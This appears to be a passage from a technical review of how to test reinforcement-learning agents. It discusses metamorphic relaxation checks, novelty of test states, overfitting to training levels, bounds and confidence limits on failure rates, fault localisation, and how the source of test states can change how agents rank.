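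Another approach avoids the planner by comparing the test agent with itself. The tester takes a state from which the agent succeeds and makes it easier. If the agent now fails, it must be at fault, because success was possible even from the harder state. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) used this method to find avoidable failures in three single-agent games. *Gimitest* (2026) applied it to Cart Pole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole balanced, by reducing the pole's initial tilt. It found more than 100 cases in which the agent coped with the larger tilt but not the smaller one.

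This argument holds only if the tester has correctly judged which state is easier. A smaller tilt isn't always easier, because a pole that is already swinging back towards the vertical may overshoot. However, *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) reports that checks comparing related states found bugs much more quickly than searches did, and that combining the two gave the best results in almost every case.

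For most off-trajectory tests, it makes sense to start with the source agent's continuation, because the tester already has that agent. The tester can then use a planner or the two-action check on the states from which the source agent also failed. Benchmark agents are worth the effort mainly when the tester wants to know whether different training would help.

### Was the state new to the agent?

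A developer who kept a record of training can check whether the agent visited a test state, but an exact match is a poor criterion. A simulated robot almost never repeats a state exactly, so nearly every start state would count as new. In an Atari game, a different score on the screen can make a state count as new without making it harder. The tester needs a measure of distance that ignores such details, and choosing one means judging which differences matter for the task.

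The record may also be incomplete. The replay buffers of Lan and colleagues' ordinary SAC agents, for example, held nothing from the first two million training steps. Even a complete record shows only which states the agent visited, not whether it can still handle them. The PPO agents in the T-Maze coped with the ice early in training but later lost that ability. A pass from a state visited long ago therefore shows retention rather than generalisation.

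Another possible check is to measure how far the network's last-layer activity in a test state is from its activity in training states, as Witty and colleagues did on Amidar. A large distance suggests that the state is new to the network, but a small one doesn't show that it is familiar, because the network may have discarded whatever makes the state different. If the reciter tracked only the piece's column, the distance between squares (3, 4) and (3, 3) would be zero, even if the agent had never been on (3, 4).

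Counting only the most distant states as new would bias the test in another way. The Amidar agent did worst in those states, so a tester would find few passes. The distance measure can help explain failures, but it can't show that a pass came from a new state. It also requires access to the agent's network, which a company selling use of the agent may not allow.

An outside evaluator without training records can still report a failure from a winnable state as a gap in the agent's ability. A pass supports the claim that the agent can now continue from similar states, but not the stronger claim that it can handle situations it never practised. Someone who only wants to use the agent in states like the one tested may not need the stronger claim.

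To make that claim, the evaluator needs states that the agent can't have met. Edited game states meet this requirement if the developer trained only on the unedited game. The evaluator can also divide an environment into levels before training and keep some of them out of training.

### Agents that passed random starts and failed new levels

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) held levels back in this way and found that random starts and sticky actions largely failed to reveal which agents had overfitted. Their agents moved through small mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding those with negative ones. Each level had its own arrangement, and the best possible reward was always 2.1. The researchers trained the agents on between 10 and 10,000 levels and tested them on others.

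In some versions, each object's reward in the training levels had a 50% chance of being reversed. The reversals were fixed for each level, so an agent could memorise them, but this would not help on a new level. The table shows the average reward of the three best agents with convolutional networks in the simplest type of maze.

| Training levels | Ordinary rewards, training levels | Ordinary rewards, new levels | Reversed at random, training levels | Reversed at random, new levels |
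|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With ordinary rewards, agents trained on 10 levels and agents trained on 10,000 both had perfect training scores, but those trained on 10 scored below zero on new levels. With reversed rewards, agents could memorise up to 1,000 levels almost perfectly.

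Zhang and colleagues then tested agents that had trained without added randomness. They used the agents' training levels and added sticky actions, random starting positions, or both. The overfitted agents still scored highly, and no amount of stickiness clearly separated agents trained on 10 levels from those trained on 10,000. Training with random starting positions slightly improved scores on new levels, but the agents could still fit randomly reversed rewards almost perfectly.

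Sticky actions changed the states only slightly, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks tolerate such changes automatically. Passing from random starts is more surprising, because these can put the agent anywhere in the maze. An agent may pass because it explored most of a small maze during training and learned where the good objects are from every position. Witty and colleagues' table-based agent would pass for the same reason.

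Starting an agent elsewhere can still be useful despite these results. Whether randomness reveals a weakness depends on what it varies. Here, random starts varied the agents' position, but their weakness was that they knew only certain levels. Lan and colleagues' robot agents struggled with unfamiliar postures, a weakness that the small random variation at their usual start didn't reveal. Zhang and colleagues recommend separate training and test sets even when the environment is random, and that advice still seems right for claims about new levels.

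### From the tested failure rate to the rate in use

Suppose all the start states were winnable and the agent failed from 2% of them. The rate in use could be higher or lower, depending on how often each state occurs there. Let p(s) be the probability of start state s in the test, q(s) its probability in use, and f(s) the probability that the agent fails from it. If no state is more than C times as likely in use as in the test, then q(s) ≤ C × p(s) for every s, and

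failure rate in use = Σ q(s) f(s) ≤ C × Σ p(s) f(s) = C × tested failure rate.

If the failure rate in the test is 2% and C = 10, the failure rate in use is at most 20%. Suppose a test has 100 equally likely start states, and the agent always fails from two of them and never from the others. If each of those two states makes up 10% of the starts in use instead of 1%, the agent fails 20% of the time, which is the limit. It never fails if neither state occurs in use.

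*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) uses the same kind of ratio to bound how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one when training starts from a different distribution of states than the best policy visits. The ratio is smallest when the starting states cover every state the best policy visits, which is also a good reason to spread test states widely.

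If the test omits a state that occurs in use, p(s) is zero there and no finite C exists. The test then puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, because the agent might fail every time in the omitted states. The tester can set a limit only by estimating how common those states are. If they make up at most 1% of starts in use, and C = 10 holds for all the others, the failure rate in use is at most 20% + 1% = 21%.

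C is hard to know in practice because it has to come from data about use, such as records of when drivers hand control to a car, and a new product has no such data. When states vary continuously, the tester also has to group similar ones and assume that the agent fails about equally often across each group. The calculation also assumes that f(s) is the same in testing and in use. If a recurrent network starts the test with a blank memory but has a full one in use, even a perfect match between the start states won't make the limit valid.

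### How many start states are enough?

The tested rate is itself an estimate from a limited sample. If the true failure rate is f and the start states are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this chance is 5%. For 500 runs,

(1 − f)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%.

If no run fails, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. If the agent fails 10 times in 500 runs, the tested rate is 2% and the upper limit is about 3.4%. With C = 10, the upper limit on the failure rate in use is 34%, instead of the 20% calculated from the tested rate.

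Start states from the same run are usually not independent. For example, the 500 start states that Lan and colleagues took from each source agent came in groups of five per run. If the correlation between outcomes within a run were 0.5, the clustering formula used earlier for human starts would give a divisor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The 500 states would then carry about as much information as 167 independent ones, and the upper limit after no failures would be about 1.8%. With C = 10, a test with no failures would still allow an 18% failure rate in use. The correlation of 0.5 is only an example. A tester should estimate it from the results, but this is impossible when every run has the same outcome.

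This limit also applies only to states from that one source agent. Suppose the test agent has had no trouble with states from ten independently trained source agents. The same formula with n = 10 then gives an upper limit of 26% on the chance that a new source agent would leave states the test agent can't handle.

### Failures that an average hides

An agent that fails from one start state in 1,000 has a 61% chance of getting through 500 independent starts without failing. A low average failure rate can also hide a situation in which the agent always fails. If an agent loses whenever two enemies approach from opposite sides, and never otherwise, and this happens in 2% of the test states, its failure rate is 2%. An agent that fails 2% of the time from every state has the same average, but only the first agent can be made to fail every time.

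An opponent who knows about the weakness can create that situation on purpose. The ratio bound doesn't protect against this, because the opponent can make a state that is very rare in the test the only one that occurs in use. A tester can also look for such situations. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) steered chance events towards outcomes that brought the agent closer to danger, and found many more unsafe runs than uniform sampling did.

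Counting failures doesn't show how many different weaknesses an agent has. When Mehta and colleagues ran MDPFuzz on an aircraft-collision task, it recorded an average of 183 failures, of which only nine were distinct. Steinmetz and colleagues found that the roughly 116 failed states per Blocksworld problem formed fewer than eight connected regions. Fixing one weakness might remove dozens of failures, so a large drop in the count could come from a small improvement.

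### Finding the cause of a failure

A failing start state usually differs from the agent's own states in several ways, which is why Witty and colleagues also edited one feature of the game at a time. A tester who can edit the simulator could do the same after an agent swap. For example, the tester could take a state from which the robot fell, restore the usual speed but keep the unfamiliar posture, and check whether the robot still falls. If it falls only when both speed and posture are unusual, the failure depends on the combination.

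It may also be unclear which *decision* caused the failure. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a car takes a corner and accelerates into a wall 27 steps later. Every state before the crash from which the driver could still have avoided it counts as a bug, including the one at the corner, although the decision there may have been fine. They define a fault as a decision that takes the agent from a state where some policy could guarantee safety to one where none can. Their method finds faults by working backwards along the failed run and checking whether each state was still safe. The guarantee must cover every chance outcome, so an accident that no policy could rule out doesn't count as a fault.

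They also check whether the agent could have stayed safe by changing only one decision per run. If so, the error is narrow, and a small change to the policy would have prevented it. For a walking robot that falls 40 steps after a takeover, a similar analysis could show whether one bad action made the fall unavoidable or whether the agent could have recovered until just before it fell.

An agent can fail without making any single bad decision. Steinmetz and colleagues give an example that amounts to two connected rooms, each with its own exit. If the number of moves doesn't matter, walking into the other room is a sound choice, because the agent can leave from there. But an agent that makes this choice in both rooms walks back and forth forever, even though either choice alone could be part of a successful plan.

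### Why the source of the states can change the ranking

The ranking of two agents can reverse when the test states come from a different source, even if neither agent changes. Lan and colleagues' results for Hopper, the one-legged robot, include an example.

| Source of the start states | Failure rate of SAC agents | Failure rate of TD3 agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 32.6% | 44.1% |
| TD3 | 31.9% | 19.8% |
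| PPO | 23.8% | 34.5% |
| ATLA-PPO | 30.6% | 31.4% |

With equal numbers of states from all four methods, SAC agents fail on 29.7% and TD3 agents on 32.5%. If half the states come from TD3 agents and the rest are split equally among the other three methods, TD3 agents do better, failing on 28.2% compared with 30.5% for SAC agents. A researcher could therefore change which method does better by choosing different source agents. On Humanoid, SAC agents failed least on states from SAC, TD3 and PPO agents, but SA-PPO agents did better on states from other SA-PPO agents, failing on 77.0% compared with 83.8% for SAC agents.

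In both cases, the agents overtook SAC on states from their own training method. They may have had an advantage because those states were more like their own, though the TD3 agents had no such advantage on Walker2d. Failure rates also varied so much between agents, with standard deviations of up to 36 percentage points for SAC on Hopper, that some of these reversals could be due to chance. A fair comparison should at least report results for each source separately, and an overall winner is meaningful only if the mix of sources resembles the states the agents will meet in use.
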